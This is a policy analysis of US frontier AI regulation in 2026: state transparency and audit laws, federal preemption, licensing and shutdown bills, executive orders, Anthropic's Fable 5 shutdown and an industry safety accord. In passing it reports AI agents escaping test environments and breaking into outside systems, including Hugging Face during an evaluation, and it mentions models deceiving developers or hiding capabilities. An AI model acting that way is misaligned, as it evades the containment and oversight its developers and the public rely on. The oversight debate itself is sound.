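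OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. The framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, an ability it calls long-range autonomy, and that its tests had not found this ability in the model. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

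California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If the state sued, a court would have to interpret a framework that OpenAI wrote, has reason to read in its own favor, and can change with 30 days to explain why. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for a company that breaches its framework, so OpenAI might be liable even if it was sincere. With an annual audit like the one in Illinois, an outsider with access to the records would at least have examined the question.

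The first official figures are due from 1 January 2027, when California's emergency office must start publishing an anonymised annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, was building in-house AI expertise in early 2026, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, though the case in the news at the time concerned sexualised images rather than catastrophic risk.

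### Why one national rule appeals

People who want Congress to override these laws usually base their argument on how companies make frontier models. Kevin Frazier, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, contrasts the models with pork. A farmer can build new pens for only the pigs that will be sold in California, but a laboratory can't train a separate model for Californians, because each training run may take months and cost a great deal of money. A state rule that changes how a laboratory trains its model therefore changes the product for the whole country. If fifty states make rules, some of them might contradict one another.

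Frazier is right about training, but the three frontier laws do not tell developers how to train a model. They require documents, reports, registration and (in Illinois) an audit, and a developer can publish one framework that satisfies all three. Where the laws differ, as in how quickly a company must report an incident, it can follow the strictest rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws "substantially harmonized" and says they have in effect created a national compliance standard. New York rewrote its law to achieve this harmonization.

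The argument works better as a warning about future state laws. Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November California proposed another round of legislation, including safety and security standards for developers and emergency powers for the state. If California and New York set different technical standards for models, the problem Frazier describes would become real.

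A second complaint is about democracy. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, object that legislators in four Democratic states want to impose their will on the rest of the country. The objection has some basis, since the Illinois sponsors modelled their bill on the other two partly to push the country towards a national standard. Voters in Ohio have no say over the Illinois legislature, but for now the burden on them is slight, because the state laws mostly produce public information about products they also use. That burden would grow if a state started to decide which models could be released.

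Another argument for preemption is that catastrophic risk is a federal matter. A pandemic would cross state lines, and the federal government has the intelligence agencies and weapons experts. Bullock, who opposed the preemption in the June draft, accepts much of this. He argues that Washington has far more regulatory capacity than any state and is the only government that can realistically handle the most serious national security work. This is a strong reason for Congress to pass a law, but a much weaker reason to override state laws unless they interfere with the federal one. The states have tried to prevent such interference. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and all three laws exclude the federal government's lawful activities from their definition of catastrophic risk.

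The state laws also let developers meet some or all of their requirements by complying with federal ones. In California and New York, a developer can meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has recognised as equivalent or stricter. Illinois would accept compliance with an equivalent federal law in place of its whole act, provided that the federal law also requires independent audits. Companies could therefore avoid much duplication without preemption, although state officials would decide what counts as equivalent.

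States have also sought uniform rules when they are the higher level of government. SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the Illinois act bars the state's cities from regulating frontier models at all.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the states. Other supporters of preemption say that a patchwork of state laws would help China.

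### Why the states resist

The simplest objection to overriding state laws is that the states acted and Congress did not. When Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, he told reporters that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling, according to the Daily Herald. Bonta has warned against giving Congress exclusive authority, arguing that it has a poor record on data protection and AI.

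Congress has also taken most of its ideas from the states. Bullock notes that the June draft copied some transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. Virginia considered a bill to license independent verification organizations before the draft appeared, but settled for a study, according to FPF. If a federal law stopped this experimentation, Congress would lose a source of tested proposals.

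Opponents of preemption worry most that Congress will pass a weak law and bar the states from going further. If Congress had done this with SB 53 in 2025, Illinois could not have added audits a few months later. OpenAI's offer has the same problem, because it would preserve today's duties, including audits, but also freeze them. Conservatives who like the current state laws might not mind. AEI calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But if transparency is a starting point, someone has to be free to add further requirements.

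The June draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of models for three years. Bullock thinks the laws states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 matter more than the ones they have now. As models become more capable and the risks harder to deny, states may enact measures that were politically impossible in 2026. Three years is a long time in AI policy, since even President Biden's 2023 order had not been issued three years before the draft appeared.

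This is partly a bet that states will be ambitious in future, and their record is mixed. Newsom vetoed the strictest frontier bill California's legislature has sent him, and Hochul had New York's bill rewritten. But Illinois went beyond California within ten months, and California now wants to go further itself. If states keep the freedom to regulate, it seems more likely than not that at least one large state would use it.

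### From a ten-year moratorium to a federal floor

Supporters of preemption have asked for less each time. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium in the summer 2025 budget package. It would have barred states from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision-making, and it offered no federal rules in exchange. A compromise that cut the period to five years failed, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

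President Trump's order of December 2025 then tried to achieve part of the same goal through lawsuits and conditions on federal funding, but it has not stopped states from passing frontier laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act that month and its amendments in March, and Illinois followed in July despite what Levi and colleagues call strong opposition from the administration. The order may have discouraged legislators elsewhere, though that is hard to measure. CSIS also lists frontier bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, so the idea has at least continued to spread.

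The June 2026 draft was the first of these offers to give the states' supporters something substantial in return. Its three-year preemption covered state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. States could still enforce generally applicable laws and regulate what happens after a model is deployed.

The trouble was that the draft defined "development" to include setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning a model, and testing it before deployment. Bullock expects that courts would look at what a state law does in practice, whatever its title. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court threw out California's ban on the sale of certain pork. The ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow states to do. By the same logic, courts might strike down a state chatbot law if a company could obey it only by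 retraining its model.

On that reading, the draft would have overridden far more than three frontier laws. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly have overridden a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material and Colorado's replacement for its algorithmic bias law, and that it might have overridden many states' child-safety rules for chatbots. The draft's federal provisions included no replacements for these laws. He would have accepted a trade in which states gave up their laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, incident reporting and audits in return for federal versions of the same requirements. He predicted that most AI safety advocates and groups that care mainly about children would drop their opposition on those terms.

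The July bill moved towards such a trade by dropping the general ban on development rules and confining preemption to three functions of state law. That won over Bullock and some other critics, but it left the timing problem that AVERI raised. If Congress had enacted the bill on 1 March 2027 and preemption had begun that day, Illinois's audits would never have started, and the first federal verifier might not have begun work until August 2028 or later. A clause that kept each state duty in force until its federal counterpart took effect would solve this.

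A related objection concerns severability. When American courts strike down part of a statute, they generally presume that the rest survives. A developer could challenge the federal duties, for example by arguing that a requirement to publish a safety framework violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. If it won and the preemption clause survived, the states would be unable to regulate and there would be no federal rule either, which is roughly the outcome the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1.

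This might not happen even if a court blocked the federal duties. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a valid preemption clause must regulate private parties and cannot simply give orders to states. A preemption clause left on its own could be challenged on that ground. A developer could respond that the clause gives companies a right to operate free of state rules, and the outcome is uncertain. Congress can remove the doubt by providing that preemption lapses if a court blocks the federal duties. Supporters who want a national standard, and not just an end to state ones, lose nothing by agreeing to that.

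Trahan's November revision mostly avoids the problem because it sets only a floor. If a court struck down the federal duties, little of that floor would remain for a state law to fall below. The new difficulty is how to compare state and federal laws. Illinois, for example, has whistleblower protections that the July bill lacks, but it doesn't have the bill's licensed verifiers. A court could compare such laws duty by duty, which would let a state keep its stronger provisions, or as a whole, which would put them all at risk. The final text needs to specify which method to use.

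A floor also would not give supporters of preemption what they wanted. Companies would have a federal law to follow and still face new state laws that go beyond it, such as the standards California proposed the day before Trahan released her summary. Obernolte, who backed the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, has not joined the revision. A possible compromise is a ceiling that covers only duties Congress has replaced, takes effect when the replacements do, and expires unless Congress renews it. States would lose some freedom for a few years, but the compromise might attract the Republican votes that a bill needs in the Senate.

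## Government testing or approval before release

The July FRONTIER Act and the state laws mostly let developers decide whether to release a model. Some members of Congress want the government to test the most capable models routinely and have the power to block their release.

In September 2026 the advocacy group ARI (2026) and a broad coalition, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies, argued in a letter to the Senate's leaders that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that outsiders had no real way to know whether companies were keeping their safety commitments. They asked Congress to let the government set binding standards and to require more independent examination of models before companies deploy them to customers or their own staff.

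Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, said at a technology summit in October that a "collective action problem" makes voluntary promises hard to sustain, MeriTalk reported. If one company spends three extra months on safety and its rival doesn't, the careful company falls behind, so even executives who want to be careful have a reason not to be.

This is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't show that officials should approve each model, since a fixed standard with heavy fines would also bind every company at once. The case for checking models beforehand depends more on the size of the possible harm. A fine after a pandemic would come too late to prevent it, and no company could pay for the damage.

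An earlier U.S. Senate bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, and the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* proposed a federal testing programme, mainly to give Congress evidence for later oversight. By September 2026, Senate negotiators had a draft that went further and would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also legally require AI companies to take reasonable precautions (a duty of care) and override state AI laws.

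### The SAFE AI Act

Reps. Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Don Beyer (D-VA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT) released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November 2026, and a discussion draft followed in early December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs said that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Maloy said that companies ought to show "they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use. Beyer said that the sponsors were still asking experts for changes.

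The bill keeps the disclosure duties of the FRONTIER Act, including safety frameworks and incident reports, and adds government control. According to Hashim and colleagues, who consider it the strongest of the three main federal proposals, government evaluators would be based inside the companies and would test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors also promise civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

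An evaluator who works on site can learn things that an outside reviewer would miss. The FRONTIER Act requires its verifiers to report only every six months, and a model can change a lot in that time. An on-site evaluator could watch a model's abilities develop during training and ask the engineers about a strange result the same day. Evaluators who spend years among a company's staff might come to see things the company's way, a familiar worry about the examiners that bank regulators place inside large banks. Rotating the evaluators would reduce that risk.

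The bill's most unusual provision would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that evaluates AI models, to make companies specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to AI development. CAISI could also require set levels of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

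The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and abilities might grow faster than anyone could test them. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed Pacing the Frontier, a statement asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. One response in Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can build other AI systems, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit recursive self-improvement.

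A limit on capabilities directly addresses the concern, but a developer learns what a model can do only by training it, so it could breach the limit by accident. A limit on inputs, such as computing power, is much easier to plan for and to check, but it loosens over time as better methods produce more capable models with the same computing power. The quoted wording also seems to have companies specify their own bounds. If so, the limits' effectiveness depends heavily on whether CAISI can reject a generous bound.

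California's November plan would let the state cap the computing power that a company devotes to having AIs do AI research, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. In an outline for legislation published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead proposed a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A waiting period is the easiest of these measures to enforce, if officials can tell when a company starts using a model for research.

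The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an AI agent broke into another company's systems without anyone telling it to, the victim could sue the developer. Liability covers dangers that the evaluators fail to spot, and it gives developers a reason to do more than pass the tests. It works much better for a hacked company than for a catastrophe, because after a catastrophe the developer could go bankrupt before compensating all the victims.

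Hashim and colleagues think the bill's biggest problem is timing. The emergency power would begin almost at once, but most other measures would take effect 18 months later. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, they would start on 1 September 2028. Wiblin, an AI podcast host, argues that AI systems might be able to do essentially all the work of building their successors by the summer of 2027, so any limits must be in place within nine months. If he is right, the growth limits would start about a year too late.

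That forecast could easily be wrong, and an agency does need time to write standards and hire evaluators. The FRONTIER Act requires less of the government, but its verifiers might not start work for 18 months either. Congress could still put the parts that don't need new tests into effect sooner. A waiting period or a temporary cap on computing power for automated research could begin within weeks, while CAISI worked on the standards.

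### The MONITOR Act

Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. The announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, described the bill as oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous" AI development. Schiff had written in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising ideas and that the law should require them at every company.

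Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as a full licensing regime for advanced models. Developers would need approval before releasing one, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill would have independent verification organizations evaluate the models, whereas the SAFE AI Act would use government staff.

Hashim and colleagues don't describe the test for approval, the deadline for a decision or the route of appeal, and a licensing system can be strict or almost meaningless depending on these details. A regulator who had to be certain that a model was safe could never approve one, while a regulator who only had to find that a model's benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, as under the FRONTIER Act, might approve nearly all of them. Without a deadline, an official could block a model by not acting on the application. A year-long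 appeal would not help a company whose model would be out of date by the end of it.

People who agree that someone should evaluate AI models disagree about whether private evaluators or the government should do it. A Washington Examiner op-ed, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, defends private verifiers, arguing that good tests for catastrophic risk don't exist yet. In *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, ARI replies that an independent market of private evaluators doesn't exist yet either. ARI therefore wants the government to evaluate models first, hand the work over gradually if a healthy market develops, and always keep the authority to act.

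ARI's order seems more sensible, since a verifier that depends on a few large customers has a reason to please them. There are also very few companies to check. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts roughly five frontier laboratories and points out that governments usually turn to private assessors when officials have too much work. It is less clear whether the government can find enough skilled people to check even five laboratories.

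### Shutdown powers and OpenAI's blueprint

Some proposals would give the government less power than a veto over every release. Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced one of these, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), on 23 July. It addresses how to stop a system that has already gone wrong. According to Lieu's office, the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down.

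*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a reported incident, once it had consulted the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Ordinary penalties would reach $2 million a day, and a company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day. The department would have 90 days to write its rules, which is very fast compared with the other bills.

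The bill is still in the Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in January. House Democrats have since elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-ranking post.

The bill that Lieu and Moran introduced applies to systems that companies offer to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing. Two days before they introduced it, OpenAI disclosed the best-known incident of the summer, in which an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill might not have covered that incident, because the agent was taking part in an internal evaluation and used a model that OpenAI had not released.

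The bill would also conflict with the July FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause. If Congress passed both as written, a company could use that clause to challenge a Homeland Security order.

Other proposals, including the Secure AI Development Act from Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, cover more than testing. A framework from Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would require AI companies to hold a federal charter and high-risk systems to be proven safe in isolated government facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

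OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, contains the most detailed plan for government testing without the power to block a release. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before their public release. CAISI would assess each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but the developer would decide whether to release it. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Khan annotated the plan clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology.

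CAISI would also have to finish by a deadline, and a developer could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed it. Khan's main criticism is that the rule is weakest when CAISI is busiest. If three companies submitted models in the same month and CAISI could evaluate only one in time, the other two models could be released without a completed evaluation. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission, which would keep pressure on CAISI without rewarding companies for submitting models at a busy time.

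OpenAI's plan is still better than no evaluation. If CAISI publicly warned that a model could help people make biological weapons and the developer released it anyway, the developer would face angry customers and probably lawsuits. But this pressure works best on companies with a reputation to protect, and it is weakest against the worst harms, since, as Khan notes, neither disclosure nor later liability can undo a catastrophe.

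Anthropic has accepted a stronger government role. Khan describes its June framework as resembling aviation regulation, in that the government could block or reverse deployments that failed its tests. Amodei's November outline also includes authority to block unsafe models. Both seem inconsistent with the draft bill the company has circulated, under which only a federal judge could halt a model.

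### One model under three bills

To see the differences, suppose that the July FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act are each fully in force, and that a very large developer trains a new model from January to April. In May it gives the model to its own engineers, who use it to help design the next one. It plans to sell the model in August.

The FRONTIER Act would let the company begin training in January without permission. The company would have to follow its own safety framework, and only an emergency order could stop the training. Under the SAFE AI Act, a limit on inputs or on capability growth might already restrict the size of the training run, and government evaluators would be on site to observe it. The MONITOR Act would require approval at release, so the company would not need it yet.

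The bills differ most in May. Under the FRONTIER Act, the engineers could start using the model immediately. The company would describe the risks in its next confidential summary to the Commerce Department, normally due every three months. Its verifier would also review the model, but if the verifier's last report came out in April, the next might not be due until October, two months after the model went on sale. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test the model before the engineers could use it. Under the MONITOR Act, the company would not need a licence until August, and by then the model might have done a lot of work on its successor.

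Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could publish a transparency report and release the model in August. A negative report from the verifier would not prevent the release unless the Under Secretary's rules made the corrections mandatory or the Secretary issued an emergency order. Under the SAFE AI Act, the evaluators would test the model before release, and the Secretary could block the release. Under the MONITOR Act, the company would have to wait for approval before releasing the model.

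If officials did nothing all year, the model would go on sale in August under the FRONTIER Act. It would presumably also go on sale under the SAFE AI Act if it met the standards, because the Secretary has to act to block it. Under the MONITOR Act, it would never go on sale. Government inaction is common, so this difference could matter as much as the wording of any safety test.

### Objections to a government veto

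**Delay.** If a developer released a new version every two months and each one needed a 30-day review, it would spend about half the year waiting. Users would wait too, including hospitals and the security teams that use these models to find flaws in their own software. One remedy is to exempt minor updates. OpenAI's blueprint asks for clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. Another remedy is to test during development so that little remains to check at the end, which the SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators could do.

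Developers can handle some delay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. But a company can plan for a delay more easily when it sets the date itself than when an agency does.

The delay worth accepting also depends on whether a release can be undone. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, but a company that has published a model's weights can't take them back. A veto is therefore easier to justify for a model with downloadable weights than for an equally capable one kept on its developer's servers, and a sensible licensing law would treat the two differently.

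**Incumbents.** Large companies sometimes welcome licensing because it keeps out rivals. CSIS notes that OpenAI's public support in 2023 for licensing powerful models made many people suspicious of the idea. Khan warns that even OpenAI's milder plan could impose a cost on start-ups as they reach the frontier, depending on where the threshold is set and who pays.

The fee is probably a minor problem. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford to have it tested, and government evaluators could make the test free. Khan's other worry, that today's leading companies will help CAISI write the tests, is more serious. They would favor methods that suit their own models and safeguards, and a newcomer with a different design might fail for reasons unrelated to safety. Public methods and outside validation would reduce this danger but not remove it, because most of the expertise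 is inside those companies.

**Political misuse.** All three bills would give the power to block a model to the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at will. An administration could hold up a model because it disliked the company's politics or its chatbot's answers about an election, and give safety as the reason. Critics of government vetoes can cite the administration's treatment of Anthropic in June as an example.

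But the same episode weakens the objection, because it happened without a licensing law. In its August blueprint, ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If officials are going to block models anyway, a law that makes them give reasons, meet deadlines and submit to judicial review would be an improvement.

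This reply works only if the law replaces the improvised veto. Otherwise officials would have two ways to stop a model and could choose the one with fewer safeguards. A licensing law would need something like the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause, preferably without its loophole for officials who cite a different reason. The SAFE AI Act's approach also seems safer than the MONITOR Act's in this respect, because an official who wants to block a model has to make a decision that a court can examine, while one who delays a licence application can always say that the review is continuing.

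**Internal use.** Approval at release may come too late. A company can use a model for months before selling it, and in that time someone could steal the weights, or the model could escape its test environment or help build a more dangerous successor. Requiring approval only at release might make this worse, since a slow licensing process would give companies more reason to keep their best models for their own use.

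Supporters of a release licence can answer that most misuse requires public access to the model. A terrorist can't ask an unreleased model for help with a weapon unless its weights have leaked. This is a fair reason to require a check at release, but the check doesn't address harm that a model causes by itself.

The SAFE AI Act deals with this better because its tests come before internal deployment. They are also more intrusive, and the law would need to define when internal deployment begins, since engineers run unfinished versions of a model throughout its training. The Hugging Face breach might still have happened, because the agent escaped during an evaluation, which is when the government would be testing the model. Preventing a repeat would take rules about how companies and officials contain a model while they test it, or a risk assessment before training starts, as Amodei proposes.

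## Voluntary commitments and executive discretion

The Trump administration does not want Congress to pass any of these bills for now. It thinks AI companies should police themselves under principles agreed with the White House, and that the executive branch can step in when a particular model looks dangerous. It believes new legal duties would mainly slow American companies down.

A White House spokesperson said that the June executive order was about "collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security", according to Straight Arrow News' *New executive order asks AI companies to share models with Trump admin*. In September, Vice President JD Vance praised the same preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Republican senators acted on a similar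 view that month when they blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### The June order

Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had publicly compared their early plans to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs. The draft order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May was already voluntary, but it gave the government up to 90 days of access to a model. Trump called off the signing, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, phoned to warn him that the order would slow innovation. Companies lobbied to shorten the access period to 14 days, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*, and the final version allowed 30 days.

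The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get early access. The order does not specify what should happen if officials find something alarming.

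The order counts the 30 days back from the date when the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, not from public release, as press accounts usually describe it. Partners can get a model weeks or months before the public does, so officials could see it earlier than those accounts suggest. But "up to 30 days" could also mean one day. Because the test covers only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework.

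The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Straight Arrow News interpreted this as a ban on mandatory requirements, but the clause limits only what that section authorises. Another clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and a third gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. Officials could therefore still use any other power they had to stop a model, and they did so ten days later.

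### Three models held back

Fable 5 was a public version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with extra safeguards against its use for hacking. Within days of its release, Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around some of those safeguards. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban also applied inside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees.

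The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of export-control powers in this way. These powers usually keep particular goods or technologies from certain users or uses, such as a foreign weapons programme. Here the department used them to cut off a commercial service without naming a prohibited use.

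Anthropic said that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and that other models already on the market could do what the bypass made possible. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported the second point in an open letter. But an unnamed senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Outsiders can't tell who was right because the government did not publish its evidence.

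Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the controls in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that in late June he let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organisations. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke these commitments.

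On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It had planned to open the model to everyone but limited the release at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats that approval as the moment an informal practice became formal.

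Agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, but the administration declined to publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to the document. It was also unclear whether a company that joined could still share its models with foreign governments, some of which run their own tests.

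There are decent reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could train a model to do well on a published test, and a detailed list of dangerous hacking tasks might help attackers. But these reasons don't justify hiding the rules. The Atlantic Council similarly accepts that some technical details may have to stay classified, but argues that the criteria for restricting a company's model should be public.

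### The September accord

Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, after a month of disclosures about AI agents breaking into outside systems and calls from some AI companies for a slowdown. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

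Each company promised four layers of protection, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and stop them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems
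- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended"
- an independent committee of the board that receives the teams' and auditors' reports and makes sure the company acts on them

An auditor only has to check that controls are "operating as intended," so a company with weak controls passes if they work as designed. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit has a similar weakness, but the bill has licensed verifiers, which the accord lacks. The accord's four promises also don't include publishing the auditor's findings or sending them to the government, so a bad report could go no further than the company's board.

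Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to set standards. It creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the meetings could raise antitrust concerns. Customers have already sued several of the companies for allegedly coordinating a slowdown. Congress could protect such cooperation by statute, but the signatories have only a one-page agreement.

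Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". It is not legally enforceable, although the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can in principle treat a broken public promise to consumers as a deceptive practice. President Biden obtained similar voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023. In the new accord, the companies at least acknowledge that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, so their disagreement with supporters of the FRONTIER Act is partly about timing.

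### The SI Force and its deadlines

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Its name follows an order he signed on the same day as the accord. The order directs agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman. The group has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

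Congress did not create the group, and no published executive order appears to set out its powers. It therefore has no evident authority of its own to fine a company or withdraw a model, though its members can use their own agencies' powers. None of its four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which tests models through CAISI and imposed the controls on Anthropic.

On 3 December the SI Force met the six companies and agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The commitment on the board committee is softer, as the companies "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January, according to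 a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

These dates make the promises easier to check, but their order is odd because an auditor could start work a month before the company has minimum standards to audit. If the auditor helped to write those standards, it would later be checking its own work. As Stan notes, there is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could comply by signing a contract on December 31. The year-end deadline will probably matter least to Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

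### Is this licensing without a statute?

Conner, a vice president of the left-leaning Center for American Progress who also wrote its article on the subject, argues that the administration has built a licensing system without admitting it. In his view, no single step amounts to licensing, but together they do. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The directive against Anthropic added coercion. A company that has seen a rival lose its best product in an evening is unlikely to treat the next official request as optional. Conner is certain that OpenAI took note of the directive before it agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later.

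Mondaq's *License To Model*, a law-firm analysis, similarly describes the framework as voluntary but backed by the threat of export controls. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued days after the shutdown that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it.

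Conner concedes that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects to one person having this power in secret. In his hypothetical examples, an administration gives its own party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other party, or delays one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family has invested.

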